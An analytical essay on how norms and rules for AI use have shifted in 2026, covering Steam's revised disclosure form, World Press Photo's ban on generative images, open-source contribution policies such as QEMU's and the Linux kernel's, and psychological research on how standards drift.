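Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. It now acknowledges that many development programs have AI built in, and says that "efficiency gains" from such tools are not the form's focus. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* quotes the new test, which is whether AI helped create content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". The form's examples of such content are artwork, sound, narrative and localization, and no longer include code.

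| Use of AI | 2024 wording | January 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Finished art, sound or writing | Disclose | Disclose |
| Code written with an AI assistant | Disclose | Probably no need |
| Concept art that players never see | Disclose | Probably no need |
| Images for marketing | Not mentioned | Disclose |
| Content generated during play | Disclose | Disclose |

Steam's new AI disclosure form probably doesn't require developers to disclose code helpers, but calling them "not the focus" doesn't quite exempt them. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam's rules* takes the phrase to mean that they need no disclosure, while PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* says only that this is presumably so. PCGamesN considered the new form more a clarification than an overhaul.

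Valve's rewrite of its AI disclosure documentation clearly made a difference for some studios. A studio that had an AI write all the code for a game with hand-painted art had to disclose this in 2025 and probably doesn't have to now. The code ships with the game, and the game can't run without it, but players don't see or hear it. Valve's stated aim is the same before and after the rewrite, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026): studios' answers are meant to help customers see how a game's content matches their expectations. Valve changed which uses of AI it counts as relevant to those expectations.

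Valve made this change openly and gave a reason in the form, so it was a revision. But the reason was that software makers had already put AI into the tools developers use every day, a change no game store had decided on.

#### Was the narrower definition better?

There is a good argument for Valve's choice to leave out the most common behind-the-scenes uses, which keeps the label for differences that players can see or hear. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which has a rival store, says AI labels make no sense for games because nearly all future production will involve AI. If using a coding assistant were enough to require a label, he might soon be right, since shoppers learn nothing from a label on every game.

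Players and developers also care about AI use they can't see. Valve acknowledged in its earlier documentation that many artists were "rightfully concerned about exploitation and misuse". If a studio generates its concept art, a concept artist may lose work whether or not the pictures appear in the game. In a GamesIndustry.biz survey published shortly after the rewrite and reported by PC Gamer, 88.4% of games workers said Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI. When Larian, a large studio, faced a backlash over using AI tools early in the development of its game *Divinity*, it promised not to use them even for concept art. Valve's new form would probably not have required Larian to mention those tools, so part of Larian's audience was holding it to a stricter norm than Valve's.

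Steam's customers in general may be more relaxed about AI. GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* reports that 43% were totally fine with AI in games. This is a single measurement, so it can't show whether they used to mind more. Someone can also be fine with AI in games and still want to know which games have it.

#### Half of new games

AI disclosures on Steam have increased rapidly. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* cites counts from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam, showing that 12% of games released in 2024 carried a disclosure, rising to 22% in 2025 and 42% in 2026 up to the start of December. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) takes its 49.9% figure, which is for October, from a community analysis of 63,600 releases and compares it with 1.7% in January 2024. That baseline is too low to be fair,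 because developers only had to start disclosing that month.

The narrower definition can't explain the rise, since by itself it would have reduced the number of disclosures. Art is the most common use that developers declare (松本, 2026, *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*), so much of the growth is in a use that both versions of the form cover. Established studios may not have changed their habits, though. Steam had 29,554 new games by the start of December 2026, against 21,170 in all of 2025, and many of the extra ones may be small games that people could make quickly only because they had AI.

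The figures also depend on what developers choose to report. Some may hide their use of AI, and others declare more than they need to. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks* describes a remake that carried a disclosure even though its developer, Crystal Dynamics, called the finished content human-crafted. Valve said in November 2026 that its reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use, but a reviewer would probably struggle to tell from a finished game whether a person or an AI painted a background.

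### News photographs

World Press Photo, which runs an annual contest for press and documentary photographers, loosened its rule on AI for only a few days. In November 2023 it announced that entrants in its experimental Open Format category could use generative AI, as long as camera photographs remained the source and central part of the work. On a page it keeps archived, it explained that Open Format winners had often laid graphics and text over their photographs, and that restricting the tools for making those parts would be illogical. It still banned generated images and generative fill, which adds invented material to part of a picture, in the other three categories.

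Photographers protested, and on 20 November the organisers banned both in Open Format too. World Press Photo's *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* (2023) thanks them for "honest and thoughtful feedback" and cites accuracy and trustworthiness as reasons for the ban. PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023) describes the same feedback as outrage.

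The rule has hardly changed since. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, which sets out the rules for the 2026 contest, repeats much of the 2023 text almost word for word. Photographers may make limited use of AI to reduce noise, adjust levels or select an object, as long as the tool neither adds information to the picture nor removes any that the camera captured. The rules still forbid using AI to enlarge a picture, and they list the same two banned products as in 2023, Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI.

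I think the main reason it held is that the organisers had a test that didn't depend on AI.

The organisers define a photograph as a record of a physical moment, made when light reaches a sensor or film. Adding or removing people and objects breaks the rules, whether the photographer uses a generative model or a cloning brush. When ordinary editing software gained AI functions, the organisers could therefore apply the same test to each one. Valve, by contrast, had defined its category by the use of AI tools and had to redraw it once those tools became widespread.

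The contest's purpose also matters, because World Press Photo wants the public to be able to treat winning pictures as evidence of what happened, and a small invented detail can undermine that. It also loses little by turning away a few honest pictures, while Valve earns nothing from games it refuses to sell. The contest can also enforce its rules better, because two independent analysts compare entries with the original camera files at a later stage of judging. A reviewer at Steam can check far less in a finished game.

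### Generation inside ordinary tools

Even this test is difficult to apply when a photographer uses AI without setting out to make an AI image. For example, a photographer might use Adobe Super Resolution to make a larger print of a distant street sign. The sensor recorded only a few pixels for each letter, so the software fills in the rest using patterns learned from other images, and the letters may come out sharp but wrong. The 2026 rules disqualify the entry, even though the photographer only wanted a bigger picture.

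World Press Photo allows noise reduction within limits, though it can involve similar guesswork. A program trained to remove grain estimates what each speckled patch would have looked like in better light. It usually adds much less made-up detail than a program that enlarges images, but there is no obvious point at which cleaning up recorded information becomes adding new information. The organisers and jury decide what is acceptable.

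Phones make the problem worse because they do much of the processing before the photographer sees the picture. Photographer Glyn Dewis writes in his blog post *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* that the 2026 contest accepts phone pictures only if taken in standard mode. Portrait mode, panoramas and HDR, which combines exposures to keep detail in both bright and dark areas, disqualify an entry, though none of them needs generative AI. Dewis points out that the rules exclude a fair amount of ordinary, honest photography.

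A ban on "AI images" would therefore allow some things that worry the organisers and prohibit others that don't. A rule restricting phones to standard mode is easier to follow, but manufacturers choose what standard mode does, so they partly decide what the rule allows. If a manufacturer added generative sharpening to standard mode in a software update, a photographer could obey the phone rule and unknowingly break the ban on generative tools with the same picture. Comparing the entry with the original file might not reveal this, because the phone would have saved the invented detail in the original.

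## Code: bans, disclosure tags and reversals in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their source code for anyone to read, copy and change under a licence, and many depend on contributions from strangers. They often keep their rules on AI assistance alongside the code, so anyone can look up old versions of a rule and see who changed it. Many software projects argue over a rule's wording on a public mailing list before adopting it, whereas Valve and World Press Photo announced their rules once they had written them.

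### How a project accepts a patch

QEMU is a program that lets one computer imitate another. Contributors email patches, which are proposed sets of changes to the program, to a mailing list, where other developers comment on them. A developer who finds a patch acceptable replies with a "Reviewed-by" line. The maintainer responsible for that part of the program then queues the patch for the main version. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, contributors open a pull request instead, but the steps are similar.

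The contributor must also sign off every commit (a recorded set of changes) by adding a line with their name. They do this to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which QEMU's *Code provenance* reproduces in full. Under the DCO, the contributor certifies that they wrote at least part of the code and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows this, or that they are passing on unchanged code that someone else certified in the same way. The maintainer checks for this line and adds another.

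A developer who signs off code under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) certifies that they have the legal right to submit it, whatever its quality. They can't honestly sign off code copied from an employer's private product, even if it is excellent. AI output is hard to certify because models learn from code under many different licences and may reproduce some of it, and the person submitting the output usually can't tell when this has happened.

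### QEMU's ban

QEMU adopted its ban in 2025. In *docs*, the patch that introduced it, Berrangé wrote that the project would not accept contributions where the use of AI code generators was "either known, or suspected". Berrangé expected the legal questions to be resolved and the tools to mature, and thought it best "to start strict and safe, then relax". While revising the patch, Berrangé added notes that the policy might change as the law became clearer and that contributors could ask for exceptions.

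QEMU's ban on AI-generated code rests on the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), which requires contributors to understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit. That status was legally unsettled for AI output, so QEMU considered it unclear how anyone could certify it. Even a model trained only on open-source code could mix licences incompatible with QEMU's. Developers could still use AI to research algorithms or find bugs, as long as none of its output ended up in the patch. They could also use spell-checkers and scripts that make predictable replacements, since QEMU doesn't count those as generating code.

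In September 2025, within months of the ban, another QEMU developer, Paolo Bonzini, clarified in *docs/code-provenance* (Bonzini, 2025) that the policy covered generated content, not the tools. He also wanted requests for exceptions to be a friendly discussion. He explained that an exception would not "solve the AI copyright problem" but would mean that the project was comfortable with an argument a reasonable contributor could make. That month he also proposed an exception for mechanical changes, where the creativity lies in deciding what to change. The policy still listed no exceptions in May 2026, so the proposal apparently failed or stalled.

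### The proposal to relax it

On 28 May 2026, Bonzini proposed replacing the ban with a list of permitted uses (Bonzini 2026, *docs/devel*). He based most of his explanation on a message by Kevin Wolf, who had reviewed and approved the ban a year earlier.

Bonzini wrote that the legal concern was unchanged, but that a complete ban had been easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable and became harder to justify as the tools improved. He also thought the legal risk now looked smaller, because projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble and organisations such as the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. Both Bonzini and Wolf post from Red Hat addresses. Bonzini acknowledged that a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would be a long distraction.

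His other concern was reviewers' time. AI makes a patch cheaper to write but no cheaper to understand, and perhaps more expensive, since a reviewer can't assume that the author has thought through every line. He therefore limited AI to changes that would be easy to remove if a copyright problem came up and that wouldn't bury the reviewers. Bonzini posted a second version the next day, with these conditions:

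| Kind of change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mechanical changes | Preferably use a conventional tool that gives predictable results |
| Small bug fixes | At most 20 lines, not counting tests, and the author must be able to explain them |
| Documentation and comments | Check the structure and every technical detail |
| Tests | Confirm that each test checks the intended behaviour |
| Anything else, or large amounts of AI-generated code | Ask the maintainer first, who may refuse |

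Contributors would also add an "AI-used-for" line to the commit message to show whether they had used AI for code, tests, documentation or research. They would not have to name the model, and they could leave the line out if they had used AI only for autocomplete or to check a patch before sending it. In the first version, Bonzini described the unusual tag as also a way to check that the author had read the policy. He dropped that from the second version, which describes the tag as a reminder of the author's DCO obligations and a guide for reviewers.

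#### Objections on the mailing list

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, agreed with most of this but saw a problem with letting maintainers approve larger AI contributions. If the limit exists to spare maintainers work, a maintainer can reasonably volunteer for more of it. But if it exists so that QEMU can remove tainted code without losing much of the program, one maintainer's willingness doesn't reduce the risk to everyone else, and the same limit should apply across the project.

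Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise some code as too specific to QEMU to have been copied. Bonzini gave the example of code that a person had designed and an AI had only adjusted after another program changed. These replies make some exceptions reasonable, but they don't fully answer Maydell because they assume that maintainers can recognise code unlikely to have been copied, but Bonzini's own proposal said that attentiveness and oversight were not a practical way to deal with copying.

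Maydell was least enthusiastic about AI-written documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, whereas only human readers check documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, and a model that writes it from the finished code can only describe what the code does. If the code has a bug, the documentation may describe the bug as intended behavior.

Tsirkin welcomed AI's help for developers who aren't native English speakers. Maydell didn't mind people using it to correct or translate text a person had written, but he objected to asking it for a draft "starting from nothing". The rules for prose at *Science* and LessWrong are similarly stricter about AI drafting than about light editing. Bonzini shared Maydell's concerns and said he had written a scathing review of a colleague's unedited experiment, but he still thought some uses were worth exploring.

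#### Was it adopted?

It is unclear whether QEMU adopted the proposal. One developer had reviewed the second version and another had approved it, but the discussion was then only a day old.

QEMU's practice may have changed by September. Alex Bennée, who had reviewed the original ban, wrote about AI-generated bug reports in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, a post on QEMU's blog (Bennée, 2026). He suggested that people who had automated finding bugs "might as well go a step further" and propose a patch. He warned that if the patch turned into a massive redesign, the model might have misunderstood the code. This would be odd advice if QEMU still rejected every AI-written patch, but he may have meant that people should write the patch themselves.

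Bennée's post also shows that the worry about reviewers was well founded. Bug reports began to rise sharply around March 2026, and one account filed 120 seemingly valid reports within minutes. Another report was nearly 4,000 words long, and it was hard to tell whether the problem it described mattered. QEMU permits AI in bug reports but asks people to disclose it and remove unnecessary text. Its developers have also tried using language models to sort the reports, though a person still has to decide what to do about each one.

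### The Linux kernel drops its tag

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepted AI-assisted patches but required contributors to mark them with an "Assisted-by" tag. On 8 October 2026, they agreed at a summit in Prague to drop that requirement. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes a report that people "no longer have to declare their LLM usage".

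This overstates the change. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, according to an account of the summit from the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026). The suggestion was to put this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and leave it out of the changelog, which stays with the code. Reviewers would still learn about the AI when they needed to, but someone who later looked up why a line exists would no longer find the disclosure.

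The written rule may also have changed after the decision was made. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported on 15 October that the kernel had dropped the requirement. A day later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described the change as a proposal.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, responded to concerns about the change by comparing an AI ban to a ban on text editors, which would only prove that someone could write a commit message without mistakes. According to Slashdot, he called such rules "UTTERLY STUPID" and said he expects kernel developers to understand what they are doing.

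His comparison is a better argument against a ban than against a disclosure rule. Reviewers can infer a little about whether a contributor understands a patch from knowing that an AI wrote it, for the reason Bonzini gave, but nothing from knowing which text editor the contributor used. The tag would matter much less if contributors reliably understood what they submitted, and Torvalds may think that maintainers can judge this well enough from the patch and the author's answers.

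That week Torvalds himself posted patches for an old performance problem and said that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction. He measured a 23-fold speed-up in a test designed to show the effect, and said that no real workload would gain nearly that much. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. Human-written kernel code has race conditions too, so one patch is weak evidence about AI, but the reviewers did question AI-assisted code from the most senior person in the project.

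LPAR objects that without tags it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect. It also warns that people would be unable to separate human-written code, which US copyright protects, from AI-generated code, which it doesn't. The concern here is that AI output might have no owner, whereas QEMU's developers feared it might belong to someone else. The kernel's licence, the GPL, relies on copyright to require companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code, and LPAR concludes that the GPL would become unenforceable. That is a big leap, because most of the kernel predates these tools and courts haven't settled the question.

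Libreboot, which makes free software for starting a computer, lifted its total ban on AI-generated contributions in November. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that the new policy is to reduce such contributions while allowing exceptions when necessary.

### Projects that tightened

Other projects became stricter in 2026. GCC, a widely used set of compilers, restricted AI contributions. Members of Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts code, voted 358 to 144 against projects built mostly from AI-generated code. Codeberg's decision concerns whole projects that other people run, whereas QEMU's concerns patches to its own software.

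In September, developers of the mapping program QGIS were discussing whether to ban AI contributions. In *Add QEP428*, nyalldawson proposed changing the project's policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED". Gentoo, a version of Linux, and NetBSD, another operating system, had already banned AI-generated code in 2024.

The Rust programming language project is harder to classify. In August, Nelson (2026) announced in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that five Rust teams had adopted rules on LLM use for the project's main code repository. People were already contributing with AI, and Nelson approved of some uses, such as translating messages. The policy is not Rust's official position on AI and doesn't cover the whole project.

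Nelson's complaints were mostly about the effects on the community, not copyright. Polished work no longer showed that its author had made an effort or understood it. Easier writing worsened the shortage of reviewers, and some people were just copying text to and from a chatbot. Before adopting the policy, the project had handled such cases through dedicated channels and moderation rules, which Nelson thought conflicted with being open and welcoming. A newcomer would have found the enforcement hard to predict, much as an established LessWrong user would have under that site's first policy.

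A project might also write a policy to influence what people expect of each other. In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, about the Linux desktop project, Petridis (2026) argues that this is the point of such policies and that other projects' policies have missed it. In Bicchieri's terms, a policy can change normative expectations by telling contributors what their colleagues disapprove of. One reason to doubt that this works is the finding by He and Bu that journal policies made no difference to the growth of AI text. Policies may have more effect in open source, however, because a patch usually has to get past a named maintainer who knows the policy and can ask about the code.

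### What the policy counts show

The cases above made news or caused arguments, so they may not be typical. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, is broader, starting with the policies of 32 organisations and growing to 70 by March 2026. RedMonk recorded whether each organisation permitted AI, banned it or was undecided, when it adopted its policy, whether it required disclosure, and how concerned it was about quality, copyright and ethics. Policy adoption has accelerated since 2023.

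RedMonk's collection is a useful directory, but the share of each type of policy in it would be a poor estimate for open source as a whole. The analyst gathered the policies she could find, then added others that readers suggested. Readers may be more likely to suggest striking policies, and projects without a policy are likely to be missing.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity. They excluded copies of other projects and repositories with fewer than 100 commits or none in 2026. They searched the contribution guidelines and files with names such as "AI_POLICY" for terms related to AI, read the matches, and found 118 policies.

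| Content of the policy | Repositories | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI assistance | 60 | 51% |
| Permits it without encouraging it | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids it | 26 | 22% |
| Requires disclosure | 60 | 51% |
| Requires human oversight | 88 | 74% |

The table omits the largest group, the 882 of 1,000 repositories for which the search found no policy. Less than 3% of all 1,000 explicitly discouraged AI assistance. Maintainers without a policy might not mind AI assistance, might not have had a problem with it yet, or might judge each patch on its merits. The search could also have missed rules kept elsewhere, and it left out projects that GitHub doesn't host.

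The disclosure figure is probably a little high. Hora and Robbes list the software framework Electron as requiring disclosure, but the passage they quote only encourages it. Other policies ask for disclosure when AI made a "significant" or "meaningful" contribution, without saying how much that is. Four projects explicitly state that disclosure is unnecessary. The database project ClickHouse, for example, calls AI "a normal developer's tool, similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard".

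None of this shows which way norms are moving. If 78% of policies allow AI today, many of those projects might have dropped a ban, or they might have always allowed it and only recently written that down. The share could rise while every existing policy became stricter, if enough other projects adopted permissive ones. Because repositories keep old versions of their files, researchers could check what each of the same 118 projects required at intervals of a few months since 2022, including when it had no policy. This would separate projects that changed their rules from projects that wrote their first ones.

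### Crediting AI in commits

Commit messages show some of what developers do, whatever the rules require. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, searched GitHub for commits from 2023 to 2025 whose messages contained the names of AI tools or phrases such as "AI generated", and ended up with 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories. Software sorted them by wording, counting "generated by Copilot" as explicit credit, "ChatGPT helped" as implicit credit, and "adding Copilot support" as a mention only.

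The share of commits that explicitly credited AI rose from 0–2% in the first half of 2024 to 39.5% in November 2025, while the share that mentioned AI at all was between 80% and 100% each month. Kraishan concludes that developers became more open about what AI had done, rather than talking about it more often, as a norm of transparency developed.

The steady rate of mentions can't support that conclusion, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for mentions of AI. Nearly all the commits in the sample would mention AI in any month, even if its use on GitHub had grown tenfold. A commit can also mention AI without AI having helped write it. For example, someone who adds Copilot support to a program may have typed every line by hand. Mentions of this kind make up 65% of the sample.

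Explicit credit became more common in the sample, but a change in tools could explain most of the rise. Explicit credit appeared in 80.5% of commits associated with Claude, compared with 9.0% for GitHub Copilot. Claude's monthly rate ranged from 60% to 77% with no clear trend, and Copilot's rose only from 0% to 7.4%. If 70% of Claude commits and 5% of all others gave explicit credit, the overall rate would reach 40% once Claude made up a little over half the sample, without any change in users' habits.

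Much of that credit may not reflect a developer's choice. In 2025, Claude Code by default added a line to commit messages crediting itself. Kraishan attributes Claude's high figure to a culture of transparency, but a default setting that most people leave alone would produce the same figure. The overall share also jumped from 6% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, which is very fast for thousands of unconnected projects to change their minds about disclosing AI use.

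The sample is also weak evidence about projects like QEMU. About 93% of the commits analysed come from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, and most come from repositories created in 2023 or later, although Kraishan describes choosing repositories that had at least 100 stars and existed before 2023. In the older repositories, explicit credit rose to 20.2%, about half the level in the newer ones.

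#### How reviewers responded

Kraishan could link 3,239 commits to pull requests, where other developers discuss a change. The 311 commits that explicitly credited AI received 3.68 comments on average, against 3.05 for those that only mentioned it. Questions made up 38% of the comments in the first group and 31% in the second. The number of formal reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone was close to neutral in both groups. Kraishan interprets this as curiosity rather than hostility.

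These differences are small, and the two groups contain different kinds of work. Reviewers may ask questions about AI-written code that they wouldn't ask about a change adding Copilot support, whether or not the contributor credits the AI. Kraishan measured tone by counting positive and negative words, with "bug" among the negative ones, so a polite refusal could be scored as neutral. To find out how disclosure affects acceptance, researchers would need to compare how often maintainers accept similar AI-written patches with and without the credit line.

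Still, the results show no sign of a heavy penalty for disclosing AI use. Developers who hide it because they expect a backlash may therefore be overestimating the risk, at least in small projects. If so, seeing others disclose without trouble might change their minds, as Bicchieri's theory suggests. The rise among Copilot users fits that explanation but is too small to show that anyone was following an example.

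### Revision in public

Open-source projects provide the clearest examples of revision. At QEMU, anyone can look up who wrote the ban, who proposed relaxing it a year later, what reasons each gave, and which of those reasons a colleague found hard to reconcile with the exceptions. Outsiders can therefore examine whether QEMU's reasons justified the change. Hardly any of this information is available for *Science*, whose editors published their decisions but not their drafts.

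Enforcement leaves much less of a record. Under the ban, QEMU would decline a patch if a reviewer merely suspected AI use, but a reviewer could also ignore the patch or stop asking where such code came from, without changing the policy or writing to the mailing list. Reviewers might have begun accepting AI-assisted patches well before May 2026, in which case Bonzini's proposal would partly describe a norm that had already drifted.

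The kernel's decision will also make AI use harder to track. With "Assisted-by" in the changelog, researchers could count declared AI use from the code's history. If disclosure moves to cover letters, they will have to find the original emails and match them to commits. A fall in the number of tags will also no longer mean that developers are using AI less or hiding it more.

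## What moves the line

If QEMU's reviewers did start accepting AI-assisted patches before anyone proposed relaxing the ban, something other than the published arguments changed their standard. Researchers have described several processes that could cause such a change. Most were described before chatbots existed, so much of the evidence comes from studies of other things, including coloured dots, jars of pennies, space shuttles and fish.

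### Comparison with recent cases

People judge a case partly by the cases they have just seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there for the last 650. By the end, the second group called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had not changed.

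Knowing about the change didn't prevent the effect. In later versions, the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, asked some to keep their answers consistent, and offered some a chance of a $10 bonus for consistency. The shift appeared every time, though it was smaller in the group offered money. The instruction alone didn't reduce it.

The researchers found the same shift with threatening faces and with research proposals. For the proposals, which are closer to what a reviewer judges, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 studies. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected ambiguous ones more often.

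In all of these versions, people became stricter as bad cases disappeared. AI-assisted work has been getting more common, so the reverse condition matters more here. Levari and colleagues tested it once, with 22 students, by raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. Participants became less likely to call dots in the middle of the range blue. If editors respond the same way as heavily AI-written manuscripts become more common, moderately AI-written ones should gradually stop bothering them. But one experiment with 22 people judging dots is weak evidence about editors, and the researchers didn't test whether judgments of threat or ethics also loosen when bad cases become common.

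The same process could make people stricter about AI. If chatbots stop inventing references, an editor who used to reject manuscripts for invented references may start to object to bland phrasing she once ignored. To predict which way her standard will move, we need to know whether AI use or bad AI use has become more common.

Robert Wilson, a psychologist who did not work on the original study, later proposed a simpler explanation. In his model, the previous item and the previous answer always bias the next judgment, even when the mix of items stays constant. The model could use people's behaviour under a constant mix to predict how far their concept would shift when the mix changed. If Wilson is right, a person's line always shifts a little from case to case, and a change in the mix makes those shifts add up in one direction. It might also be possible to measure how susceptible a reviewer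 is to drift before any drift occurs.

#### A threshold that follows the cases

A very simple rule captures part of this idea:

c(next) = c + λ(s − c)

Here c is the reviewer's current threshold, s is the case she has just seen, measured on the same scale, and λ (lambda) is the fraction of the distance from c to s that her threshold moves. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data.

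Suppose a marker objects to any essay of which AI wrote more than 30%. The essays she receives average 50%, and λ is 0.05. The first average essay moves her threshold by 0.05 × 20, or one point, to 31. Each later step is slightly smaller because less distance remains. After n essays, the threshold is 50 − 20 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Essays seen | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 38.0 |
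| 20 | 42.8 |
| 50 | 48.5 |

By the fourteenth essay her threshold has passed 40%, so she accepts an essay that is 40% AI-written, which she would have queried at the start. Her threshold never moves by more than one percentage point at a time. The same rule can also lower it. If the next twenty essays average 20% AI-written, her threshold falls from 42.8% to about 28%, slightly stricter than where she began.

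The rule is too simple in at least two ways. If she followed it forever, her threshold would settle at the average of whatever she was reading, and she would object to roughly half of all essays however good or bad they were. Levari's participants changed their answers mainly about dots in the middle of the range, so something, perhaps a memory of what blue looks like, seems to have limited the shift. λ probably isn't fixed either. Jones and Sieck's *Learning Myopia* found that, in a classification task where each outcome was related to the one before, people's reliance on recent outcomes adapted to the task's structure.

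#### How far the finding extends

In visual search, people usually show the opposite pattern. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that when targets are rare, searchers miss them more often, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. A referee looking for fabricated papers might therefore become laxer as such papers become rarer. Feedback is one plausible reason for the difference. Levari's participants had no right answers to learn from, while someone who searches for a definite object can find out whether it was there. Most judgments about acceptable AI help look more like Levari's dot task, with no right answers to learn from.

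The original study contains its own replications, but there is less outside confirmation. According to FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on an open-science site, a researcher has nominated the study for independent replication and is looking for collaborators. PsyPost's *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* (2022) describes an extension to judgments of women's body size. Devine, one of the researchers on that extension, calls it "a big inferential leap" to explain broad social change this way.

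An explanation of AI norms would need the same leap. Nobody appears to have varied the mix of AI-assisted essays or pictures that people see and then tested whether their judgments of the same middling examples change, although the experiment would be cheap. In 2025, news audiences used far more AI without becoming more comfortable with AI-made news, which is mild evidence that the effect, if it exists here, is small.

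### Small steps

People may also miss a large change if it happens in small steps. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars of pennies. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. Each jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were right for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round.

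Both groups then judged the same six estimates of about $14. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and those who had seen the jump approved 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures over two rounds were 43% and 12%. Gino and Bazerman then paid these participants to estimate the money themselves. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23, so the gradual rise seemed to have changed how much money people saw in the jar, but by much less than the $4 exaggeration that many of them had approved.

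The payments gave approvers little reason to either approve or reject a bad estimate. An approver earned 4% of the estimate, or 56 cents on $14, but approving a bad estimate carried a one-in-ten chance of a $5 fine, which costs 50 cents on average. Even a weak influence might therefore have changed a lot of answers.

This result no longer looks reliable, though it would be a useful model of a supervisor whose subordinate gets slightly worse each week. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators record where their joint data came from, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication didn't confirm the original results, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman doesn't have the data needed to reproduce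 them. According to the podcast episode *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*, Harvard Business School found in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct, and she sued Harvard. The failed replication is a better reason for doubt than the misconduct finding, because it tested the effect itself.

Studies of people's own misconduct disagree on whether gradual steps make it more likely. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports the opposite from four experiments. In one, described in Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for a public project. Some could first invite an official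 to a banquet and later offer a private holiday. Others could offer the holiday immediately, and their odds of offering it were 4.82 times higher.

Many people came to AI help in small steps, from fixing commas to rephrasing a sentence to drafting a page. The digital painters moved similarly, from references to colours to backgrounds. But this history doesn't show that people accepted more help because the steps were small. To test that, researchers would need to see whether a comparable group that went straight from no AI help to full drafts objected more.

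### Success without visible harm

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger because she thought it was a case of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it.

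The trouble was in the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets. Engineers found damage to them after earlier flights and added a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, the shuttle took off at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

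Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* quotes the journalist Jerry Useem's summary that circumstances once classified as "not okay" are slowly reclassified as "okay". A run of successes after a departure from the standard triggers the process. The departure becomes the new standard, and people judge the next departure against it.

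The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) goes slightly too far in calling it logically invalid to treat it as such. Suppose an editor has accepted 100 AI-edited manuscripts without trouble. If 3% of such manuscripts had a serious fault, a clean run of 100 would happen only about 5% of the time, so she has some reason to think the rate is lower. But she can't tell a rate of 1% from zero, and she hasn't learned much about manuscripts unlike those 100, just as NASA learned little from flights in mild weather about a launch near freezing.

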